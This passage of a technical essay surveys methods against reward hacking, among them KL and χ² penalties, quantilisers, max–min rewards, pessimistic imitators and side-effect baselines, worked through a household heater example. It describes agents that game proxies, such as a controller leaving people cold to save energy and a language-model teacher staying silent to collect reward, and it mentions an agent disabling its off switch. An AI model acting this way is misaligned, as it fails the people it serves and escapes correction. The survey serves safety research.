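| Weight on √χ² | λ from 0.32 to 0.76 | −0.18, just below λ = 0.76 |
| Limit on √χ² | ε from 0 to 1.40 | −0.18, at ε = 0.76 |
| Quantiliser | q from 0.11 to 1 | −0.12, at q = 0.5 |

The quantiliser does well here partly because the heater has no lasting effects. When one hour's action changes the next hour's situation, the factor of 1/q applies again at every choice. With q = 0.5, a run of ten unusual actions can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it was under the user. The designer could have the controller choose among whole days, which would bring the factor back to two for the whole day. But the controller could then only repeat the kinds of day the user has already had, and the cheapest of those are likely to be days when everyone was out.

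The user also has to tolerate a controller that acts at random, and q is no easier to choose than λ. For the heater, the best q is 0.5 because the user turned the heating off after half of all departures, and a different household would need a different value.

### When no weight works

Opryshko and colleagues derive the range of useful weights in general form. Let J be a policy's proxy reward and D its distance from the reference policy. The subscripts stand for the oracle trained on the true reward (O), the hacking policy (H) and the safe reference (F). If the hacking policy is farther from the reference than the oracle is, a weight ranks the oracle first when

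(J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O) < λ < (J_O − J_F)/D_O

The heater's limits of 0.36 and 0.64 follow this formula. The lower limit is the extra proxy reward that the hack gains for each extra unit of distance, and the upper limit is the proxy reward that the oracle gains for each unit. The range is empty when the hack gains more proxy reward per unit of distance than the oracle does. No weight works if the hack has the higher proxy reward and is no farther away than the oracle.

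There would also be no suitable λ for the heater if the user were more careless. If the user left the heater on after 96 per cent of departures, heating only when someone is home would be almost as unusual as switching everything off. Heating only when someone is home would then beat copying the user only if λ were below 0.27, and beat switching everything off only if λ were above 0.70.

Opryshko and colleagues got their worst grid-world results in the rocks-and-diamonds world, where no weight ever worked for either the √χ² or the KL penalty. The agent there should collect diamonds, worth 1 each, but a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10. This false gain is probably so large that a weight strong enough to cancel it also cancels the gain from collecting diamonds properly. Even where a weight worked for one run, it did not necessarily work for the next.

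Their alternative drops the penalty and filters what the controller learns from. In Modification-Considering Value Learning, the program checks each new piece of experience before the controller trains on it:

1. It compares the reward just received with the reward that its own model predicted. If they are close, it keeps the experience.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
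3. It scores the two resulting policies with the current reward model and value estimates, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this came close to the oracle's true reward, while ordinary learners hacked the proxy. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

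The method needs starting data that contain no hacking, although it doesn't need a reference policy. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected such data in versions of the tasks with the hack removed. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the hack. In the grid world where they varied the amount of early training on such data, 300 steps were enough in every run, but without any early training the method did no better than an ordinary learner. The tomato-watering task also needed a model of the world that tracked which tomatoes were really watered.

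The starting data appear to account for much of the method's performance. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the filter and froze the reward model learned from those data, performance matched the oracle's in five of the seven tasks. But freezing the model led to reward hacking in the absent-supervisor world, where an agent can take a forbidden short cut when nobody is watching.

This method would not protect the heater's user. The user's log contains no hacking, but a reward model trained on it learns the proxy, which subtracts 2 for each hour of heating. When the controller leaves the user in the cold, the reward received exactly matches the prediction, so the program never makes the comparison. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The filter can catch a reward that suddenly departs from the pattern in the starting data, as when a switch changes the value of rocks, but it can't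 supply something the reward left out from the beginning. The energy-saving controller therefore still needs a penalty or a better reward.

### Planning for the worst true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' weight depends on r, the correlation between the proxy and the user's true reward. Many other reward functions have the same correlation with the proxy, so Liu and colleagues train the controller to do as well as possible under whichever of them gives it the lowest reward. This is equivalent to a game between the policy and an imaginary opponent who picks the true reward.

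The opponent's best choice has a simple form. Rescale the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let E be its average under the new policy. Every reward in the set, rescaled in the same way, equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times something uncorrelated with it. The opponent controls only that uncorrelated part. The shift in behaviour has a squared size of χ², of which E² lies along the proxy, where the opponent can do nothing. That leaves √(χ² − E²), and the worst-case gain over the base policy is

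r·E − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E²)

Dividing by r gives a penalty weight of √(1 − r²)/r. The earlier method, rescaled in the same way, has a weight of √(1 − r²). For the heater, this change raises the weight from 0.98 to 4.42, although subtracting E² makes the distance smaller. The new weight grows without limit as the correlation falls towards zero, while the old one never exceeds 1.

A little algebra shows that the two methods' lower bounds are above zero for exactly the same policies, those with E > √(1 − r²)·√χ². The methods rank policies differently, but the same policies are provably better than the base policy under both. No heater policy meets this condition, so Liu and colleagues' objective also leads to an exact copy of the user.

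They tested the method in the same five environments as Laidlaw and colleagues, whose algorithm is ORPO. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations of the true reward, with the base policy at zero:

| Environment | True reward: base policy | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max–min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
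| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max–min controllers beat the base policy's true reward in all five environments, while ORPO fell below it in the pandemic simulation. ORPO had the higher true reward in three of the five, but it had an advantage because its settings had been selected using the true reward in earlier experiments. Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case score, which a designer can estimate without the true reward.

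They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the pandemic simulation, these were only the proxy's features, such as infections, and left out political cost. This version achieved a higher true reward than the general one in both environments where they reported it, reaching −675 in traffic and −9.90 in the pandemic. Restricting the possible rewards in this way gives the opponent fewer absurd options. However, the designer has to list the features, and the original problem was that such a list was incomplete.

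Despite the large improvements in the worst-case columns, every trained controller in the table scored below zero on this objective. A controller that copies the base policy scores exactly zero, so training did not find the best policy for that objective, and none of these controllers came with a guarantee against reward hacking.

### Guessing the correlation wrongly

Liu and colleagues trained max–min controllers with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in four of the environments:

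| Environment | Base policy | Values of r that beat it | Best true reward | Worst true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | 0.3 and 0.4 | −733 | −1,428 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | 0.7 to 0.9 | −11.01 | −19.27 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | −33.3 | −169.3 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.96 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 8.24 | 0.13 |

Only 13 of the 36 settings improved on the base policy, and no single r worked in all four environments. Based on the traffic and tomato results, Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when r is unknown. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, r = 0.4 produced controllers that did much worse than the base policy. ORPO, with its weight calculated from the same nine values of r, beat the base policy in 15 of the 36 cases, none of them in the tomato environment. However, those values cover only a narrow range of λ, and Liu and colleagues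 note that ORPO would need a wider search.

In the glucose simulation, the lowest r gave the worst patient outcomes. In theory, guessing r too low should be harmless, because it strengthens the penalty and keeps the controller near the base policy. The poor result looks like a failure of training, perhaps because a discriminator has to estimate the divergence and a large weight magnifies its errors. Designers therefore can't rely on a low r to make the controller cautious.

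With the heater, where the calculation is exact, the problem is instead that putting the correct r of 0.22 into Laidlaw and colleagues' formula makes the controller copy the user, as does any r below 0.52. A guess between 0.52 and 0.93 makes the controller better than the user's habits, and a guess above 0.93 makes it worse. The correct value is too cautious here because the formula protects against every true reward with a correlation of 0.22, and this user's is one of the more favourable ones.

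### Choosing λ without seeing the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues could choose the weight that produced the highest true reward. The designer of a household controller can't measure the true reward and has to rely on indirect evidence.

One option is to ask the user. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of situations and actions, computing its correlation with the proxy, and using the lower end of a confidence interval to be cautious. If the heater's user rated 100 randomly chosen hours and the sample correlation was 0.22, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.40, and the formula would give a λ between 0.81 and 0.89. Every value in that range makes the controller copy the user, so more ratings would hardly help. The same ratings might be more useful for writing a better reward, although only about two of the hundred would cover hours when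 the user was at home in the cold.

A designer can plot a trade-off curve without ratings by training a controller at each of several weights and plotting energy against deviation. In *On the Joint Control of Multiple Building Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Baasch and colleagues (2021) similarly tuned reward weights for heating, cooling and window blinds in a simulated five-zone office, looking for those that saved the most energy while keeping thermal and visual discomfort below set thresholds. They argue that a facilities manager should be able to adjust the weights and move among the efficient choices, those where no further saving is possible without giving up some comfort. Their simulator could calculate discomfort directly, whereas a controller that knows only the user's habits has to use deviation as a substitute.

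The heater's curve can still guide the choice of weight. As λ falls from 0.87 to 0.70, the energy saving rises from zero to 40 per cent. It is still only 43 per cent at λ = 0.50, then climbs steeply to 100 per cent by λ = 0.25. On the flat stretch, the controller has made the savings that fit the user's habits but very few of those that contradict them. A weight near the upper end of this stretch, such as 0.7, is a sensible choice, and the designer can find it without putting a value on a cold hour. The flat stretch would probably be less distinct in a house with many devices, or where the user's wasteful habits are as regular as the useful ones.

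The designer can then test the choice of λ in a pilot with the user. The pilot starts with a λ high enough that the controller copies the user, then lowers it in steps and counts the overrides at each step. Starting high keeps the early mistakes small, and a user who gets cold can quickly override the controller.

However, overrides are a slow way to compare nearby weights. This user is at home for 84 hours a week. The controller would leave about 10 of those hours cold at λ = 0.7 and about 14 at λ = 0.5, compared with 3 under the user's own habits. If every cold hour led to one override, and the weekly counts varied as independent random events do, the designer would need about seven weeks at each setting, or most of a winter in total, to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. The effect of a much lower weight would be clear within days, so a pilot is better for detecting a dangerously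 low λ than for finding the best one.

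## When the learned model of the user is wrong

So far the heater's base policy has been exact, but a real controller has to estimate it from a finite log, and a well-chosen λ can't make up for a bad estimate. If the estimate is too concentrated, a sensible action gets almost no probability, and the penalty for taking it becomes enormous. An estimate that is too spread out gives something the user would never do enough probability for the controller to exploit.

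### Overconfidence from a short log

Even simple counting produces false certainty. In the log with 2,880 contexts, each context had about three hours of data. If the hours were independent, one empty-house context in eight would have the heater on in all three. The ratio of counts would then give "off" a probability of zero and therefore an infinite penalty, so the controller would always have to heat the empty house in that context.

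A common fix is to add one imaginary hour of each action to every context. "Off" then has a probability of 1/5, and choosing it every time adds ln 5 ≈ 1.6 per hour to the divergence. The theorems about copying an expert in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) similarly assume a minimum probability to limit the KL divergence.

Neural networks can be overconfident in situations absent from their training data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied this in simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022). In each situation, a network trained on expert demonstrations predicts an average action μ₀ and a spread σ₀, and a KL penalty keeps the robot's policy near that prediction. If the policy has the same spread and an average of μ, the KL divergence is (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²).

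Suppose a family that always heats to 20 °C goes on its first winter holiday. Lowering the target to 16 °C would be sensible, but the penalty depends on how sure the network is of 20 °C:

| Predicted spread | KL divergence of choosing 16 °C | Fall in divergence per degree moved back towards 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 8 | 4 |
| 0.5 °C | 32 | 16 |
| 0.1 °C | 800 | 400 |

Rudner and colleagues' proposition is about the last column. The learning algorithm follows the slope of the penalised score, and the penalty's part of that slope grows as 1/σ₀². As the spread σ₀ shrinks towards zero, the penalty's part grows without limit and outweighs the reward's part.

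In practice, the model's predicted variance does shrink in situations outside the recorded data. Standard training picks the network that makes the recorded actions most probable, and this does not push the network to predict a wide variance anywhere else. In a simulation of a hand learning to open a door, the predicted variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, where a designer would want it to be larger.

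To isolate the effect of the variance, Rudner and colleagues used a fixed prediction of the average action, which was good enough to reach 60 per cent of the best possible performance, and set the variance by hand to 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients grew very large, and the robots learned worse or stopped learning. Values below 0.001 produced numbers too large for the program to handle.

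Setting a minimum variance does not solve the problem. The networks in the main experiments already had a minimum of about 0.01. The predicted mean is also poor far from the demonstrations, so the variance has to grow there to stop the penalty from pulling the robot towards a bad action. Averaging several networks did not fully prevent the variance from collapsing either.

The proposed fix is to replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new situation with the recorded ones and becomes less certain the less they resemble each other. In the door task, every method used the same predicted averages, and only the variances differed. Robots using the network's variances succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time, while those using the Gaussian process's variances nearly always succeeded. The extra computation is modest for a small log. With 1,000 data points,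 a round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12, and with 15,000, about 20 months of hourly readings, it took 47 seconds.

Later work adopted the method but questioned its aim. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) objects that this kind of copying usually measures only the error in each predicted action. Its own approach also accounts for where the actions lead.

The Gaussian process creates a more serious problem in a household, because it removes the penalty in the situations where the energy proxy most needs restraint. In the door task, the robot was rewarded for opening the door, so even without the penalty it could gain only by doing what its designers wanted. An energy-saving controller without the penalty would switch things off.

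Overconfidence can also be dangerous. If a family has hardly ever used its air conditioner, a network may predict "off" with near certainty on the first day of a heatwave. The proxy and the penalty then both favour leaving it off, and raising λ makes the problem worse.

### Uncertainty that a controller can exploit

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL penalty is unreliable even with an ideal model of the user, one that accurately represents its uncertainty. Because its data are limited, such a model must assign some probability to some acts the user would never take, and a capable optimiser can look for the ones that raise its reward.

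Part of the trouble is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C is never longer than going via B. Suppose the user would never turn the heating off with a newborn in the house, and the imitator puts the chance at 1 per cent. A controller that turns it off 1 per cent of the time gives:

- KL(controller‖imitator) = 0, and KL(user‖imitator) = −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01.
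- KL(controller‖user) = ∞.

Training makes the imitator close to the user, and the penalty keeps the controller close to the imitator, but even together they don't ensure that the controller is close to the user. Cohen and colleagues show that the divergence between user and imitator and the divergence between imitator and controller can both be arbitrarily small while the divergence between user and controller is infinite.

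A 1 per cent chance of a cold hour might be tolerable. Their main theorem is more worrying, because it says that a controller can turn a small allowance into a permanent change of behaviour. It rests on these assumptions:

- The imitator is an ideal Bayesian one. It considers every policy that a computer program could carry out, and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the program. This is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it exactly.
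- Something happens that has never happened before in the history.
- The penalty or limit applies to the total KL divergence over the controller's remaining life.

Then there is a policy that comes as close as you like to the maximum proxy reward, and whose total divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than

K(reward) + K(event) + K(number) + d

Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes a given object. The "number" combines the reward level aimed for with the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant. The theorem does not show that this policy is harmful. That requires a separate premise, which holds for the heater because getting the maximum proxy reward means not heating at all.

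The proof pairs each program to which the imitator gives weight with a slightly longer one, which behaves identically until the new event and then maximises the proxy. Both programs fit the log equally well, because they agree on everything that has happened. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, of the first one's weight, however long the log is. Across all the pairs, the imitator therefore gives at least about a millionth of its probability to maximising the proxy from now on.

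### A newborn in the house

The controller incurs the penalty for an improbable rule only once, however long it follows the rule. Suppose a family brings home its first baby, is in all week, and would run the heater every hour. Suppose also that the rule "after the baby arrives, keep the heater off" takes 20 extra bits, a figure chosen for illustration, which corresponds to a probability of about a millionth. Keeping the heater off then has a total divergence of at most 20 × ln 2 ≈ 14, whether it lasts a day or a year.

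| | Ordinary occupied hours | First week with the baby |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of a week with the heater off | 541 | at most 14 |
| Weight λ needed to make a week of "off" unprofitable | about 0.6 | up to about 24 |

The first column uses the fixed table of habits, in which every cold hour adds ln 25 ≈ 3.2. The second is much smaller because the ideal imitator predicts each hour from all the hours before it, including those the controller chose. A few cold hours are good evidence that this household now keeps the heater off, so the imitator assigns further cold hours a higher probability and each one adds less. The effect resembles the drift of a baseline that a designer keeps re-estimating, but it needs no retraining. Over a month, the λ needed could reach about 100.

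If designers set a fixed limit on total departure from the user's past behaviour instead of a weighted penalty, the controller can also copy the user for months and then use the whole limit when something new happens. A pilot study during those months would show no problem.

Collecting more data helps only by reducing the number of simple events missing from the log. A log that covers one baby's first winter makes the second baby less novel, but not the first heatwave, the first broken heat pump or the first month of working from home. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Such events therefore still have short descriptions even after an enormous amount of data.

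That result is weaker in practice than it sounds, because the proof relies on the arrival of dates with short descriptions, like the round number 10¹⁰⁰, and these may lie far beyond the life of any house. Cohen and colleagues also argue, more persuasively here, that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time.

Changing the deviation measure may help, depending on the measure. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance is worse than limiting KL, even with perfect imitation, because a total variation limit makes only proxy-maximising actions more likely. The linear count of hours is a distance of this kind, and the only action it makes more likely is "off". χ² looks better because the same proof, applied to whole sequences of actions, allows a penalty of up to 2²⁰ (about a million), compared with at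 most 14 for KL. However, Cohen and colleagues do not examine χ², and a penalty that large could also block sensible responses to the baby.

### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. A learning agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art, played the student. Mixtral was also the teacher's base policy. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward.

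The researchers fixed the teacher's total KL divergence for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) at 10 or 20 nats, the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. They first tried the usual penalty per token, but couldn't find a weight that worked. With a low weight, the agent ignored the penalty once it had found a high reward, and with a high weight, it never started to learn. So they built the limit into the agent. They ran three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

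The teachers with a divergence budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which gave a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. These teachers also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. The teachers with 10 nats moved towards silence but couldn't sustain it as reliably.

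Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts. The figures show how often it preferred the first of each pair:

| Question | 20 nats against Mixtral alone | 10 nats against Mixtral alone | 20 nats against 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | 11.3% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% | 29.0% | 14.3% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit on total divergence, the teacher was silent more often with a limit of 20 nats and about as often with a limit of 10. The lower average per token did not keep the teacher closer to normal behaviour, so they advise engineers to watch the total.

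A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 keeps answering a student with silence. If so, the agent was much further from real teachers than from the model of them, as in the triangle example. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it.

The experiment is good evidence that an optimiser can push a predictive model into a simple pattern and keep it there with little penalty. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify that policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general. They judged the systems of the time too weak to show the full failure. Their agent also trained only a single layer on top of Mixtral, so the result is little help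 in predicting how far a stronger optimiser would get.

For simple controllers, the result matters less. The heater's table of habits does not change when the controller leaves the house cold, so the penalty recurs every hour. But the table still needs a row for hours with the baby. With one imaginary hour of each action and no real ones, that row gives heating a probability of 50 per cent, the same as for the empty house. With a KL penalty and λ = 1, the controller would heat 76 per cent of ordinary occupied hours and only 12 per cent of the hours with the baby. Using the ordinary "home" row for any unfamiliar situation would avoid this, but the controller would then heat the house throughout the family's first holiday.

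### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' alternative is to penalise departures from a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed earlier. It works as follows:

1. Keep a collection of possible models of the user, weighted by how well they fit the user's own choices.
2. Take seriously every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the better ones.
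3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. With the probability left over, ask the user.

With three plausible models, the heater's probabilities might be:

| Situation | Chance of heating, by model | Heat | Leave off | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Away | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Baby at home | 0.30, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

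If one of the plausible models is the true one, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the user does. A controller's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the user, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the user. If the user would never take an action, the imitator gives it a probability of zero, and so must any controller whose divergence from the imitator is finite.

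In this example, the controller asks about five questions in an ordinary week. The baby causes it to ask many more at first, but the answers soon make questions less frequent. If the three models start with equal weight and α is 0.001, six answers of "heat" rule out the first model and reduce the chance of a question from 69 to 9 per cent.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that questions become rarer over time, but their bound is extremely loose. If the designer gives the true model a starting weight of one in ten and accepts a 1 per cent risk of wrongly dropping it, the bound for a heater with two actions still permits a question every hour for 57 million years.

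The imitator did far better in the simulated example, where it had to learn the restaurant preferences of a travel agency's three clients from about half a million possible models. It made about 487 queries in 32,768 steps. Roughly three-eighths of those steps involved a client's request, so it queried on about 4 per cent of the steps where it had a decision to make. No client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the clients' tastes never changed, and the simulation included no event like the arrival of a newborn.

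The guarantee also requires one of the candidate models to match the true user, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. Nobody yet knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for anything as large as a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible. Rudner and colleagues' results support their caution, since models trained on the same data can all be overconfident on the same inputs.

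*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that computers can run. The program draws an answer from one of several models and tends to reject it if the lowest probabilities the models assign to it are small. After R rejections it gives no answer. Its risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the safest models, even if nobody knows which those are. At its strictest setting, R = 1, it gives the same 69 per cent for the baby as the pessimistic imitator. With R = 5, it would decline only 16 per cent of the time, but could be up to five times as risky as the safest model. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may agree too little for the method to be useful. They did not test it as a base policy for a penalised controller.

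Another option is to build the caution into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overrating responses. Language models trained with it performed well without any KL penalty, even though they moved far from the base policy. This weakens the case that distance is itself dangerous. The method would do little for the heater's designer, however, because the proxy leaves out warmth, and pessimism about an accurate meter reading would not add it.

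The case for asking for help is strongest where a mistake can't be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial and error works only if no single error does too much harm. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner can do well even when some errors are permanent, if it can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. Both its questions and its losses become rare relative to the number of steps.

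The controller's questions would come when they matter most, because a cold hour is a nuisance for a healthy adult but a real danger to a newborn. They would also come when the parents have the least patience for them, perhaps at three in the morning. If nobody is awake to answer, the controller can't just wait, because the heater would stay off. The designer therefore needs a fallback for unanswered questions, and for the heater an ordinary thermostat set to 20 °C would do.

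## How this differs from side-effect penalties and impact measures

A fallback thermostat determines what happens in the house when the controller doesn't act. Researchers who study side effects use this kind of reference for every decision, subtracting a penalty for the difference between the actual world and the world as it would be if the machine had done nothing. Their formula is the same as the heater's, but the baseline is usually different, and a penalty with the wrong baseline favours the policy it was meant to rule out.

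### Damage to things the task never mentioned

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem of side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way and the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because they disturb an environment that may already suit the people in it.

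The robot in this story does its job of delivering the box, while the all-off controller breaks nothing but fails at its job. Amodei and colleagues classify that kind of failure separately, as reward hacking. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.

The boundary is not sharp, because the vase and the user's warmth are both things a proxy ignored. In practice, the two cases differ in which part of the reward the designer got right. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits a reward into a task part and an environment part. Designers can usually write the task part, since they built the system for that task. The environment part has to cover everything else, and an impact penalty is a rough substitute for it. The heater's proxy has no task part, because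 it doesn't reward warmth.

*RLVP* (2026), a paper on adding automatically checkable penalties to an agent's reward, calls the same collapse an "inaction trap". When the reward consisted only of penalties, task success fell to zero in every training run. The paper recommends keeping a reward for the outcome and penalising only actions, not omissions. That restriction doesn't suit the energy-saving controller because, without a reward for warmth, the penalty has to cover omissions such as leaving the heater off.

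### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues, whose penalty formula the heater's resembles, compare the current state of the world with a baseline state, and consider three choices for it:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

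The starting state works as a baseline only when nothing else changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that has to keep the world close to its starting state takes the dish off the belt. They call this interference. A heating controller installed in January with the house at 20 °C would likewise treat an open window or the arrival of summer as a departure to correct.

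The inaction baseline removes this incentive, since the customer eats the sushi whether or not the agent acts, but it gives the agent a new incentive to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In a second example, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. After collecting the reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. A heating controller could do the same if it got a single reward for reaching 20 °C by seven in the morning and its baseline was an unheated house. It would warm the house, collect the reward, and then run the air conditioning to cool the house again.

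*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. The agent incurs the penalty once, when it moves the vase, and gains nothing by moving it back. But comparing single steps misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The program therefore simulates both branches into the future, assuming the agent takes no further action in either. These simulations are called inaction rollouts.

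Some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should then close it so the wind doesn't knock over a vase inside. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, so it gains nothing by closing it. Opening the door was only a means to the task, unlike rescuing the vase on the conveyor belt, which was the point of the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram to protect the consequences of reaching the goal while letting the agent undo everything else. They have no version for tasks without a distinct goal state, such as keeping a house warm.

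Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in *Low-impact agency*, where the agent plans over a fixed period and the program compares the whole plan with doing nothing from the start of that period. This encourages the agent to close the door during the same trip, but not to reverse something it did last year, which people may since have relied on in making decisions.

### Three ways to measure the difference

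The measures that Krakovna and colleagues compare all depend on what the agent could still do. Let N be the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

where γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if the journey is long, and 0 if it is impossible. With γᵣ = 1, only the possibility of getting there counts, and the time it takes doesn't matter. If s is the current state and s′ the baseline state, the measures are:

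- Unreachability: d = 1 − R(s; s′)
- Relative reachability: d = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)
- Attainable utility: d = average over a set of reward functions r of |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

Unreachability measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. Relative reachability averages the loss of reachability over all the states the agent could have reached from the baseline, so it grows with the damage.

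Attainable utility replaces states with goals. Vᵣ(s) is the highest total reward that the agent could obtain from state s if r were its reward function. Turner and colleagues build their method, attainable utility preservation, on the idea that many goals depend on the same things. An agent that breaks an expensive machine in a factory makes many goals harder to achieve, and the designer's real goal is probably among them. Their reward for taking action a in state s is

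R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could obtain under the i-th auxiliary reward function if it took action a first. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

The absolute value means that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues want this so that the penalty covers disabling the off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a measure that counts only losses adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out the drawback that counting gains also penalises changes that people would welcome.

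### Tests in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in small simulated worlds, with 20 runs of each. Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used one where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can take a short route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or a slightly longer route by pushing it aside.

| World | Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
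|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the dish off the belt | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail | All succeed | All succeed |
| Vase | Putting the vase back on the belt | All succeed | Most versions fail | All succeed |
| Box | Pushing the box into the corner | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails |

Unreachability fails with the box because the agent can't restore the exact starting position after either push, so both routes have the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter one. It succeeds with the sushi only by accident. The starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty is again constant and doesn't influence the agent's choice. In the vase world, a few versions with γᵣ = 1 avoid offsetting under the inaction baseline because they count only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the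 agent has no penalty to offset.

On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so those two worlds show which penalties create new problems. Only the box world, where the unpenalised agent scored 0, shows a penalty preventing damage. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and chose the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose weights by their score on true preferences.

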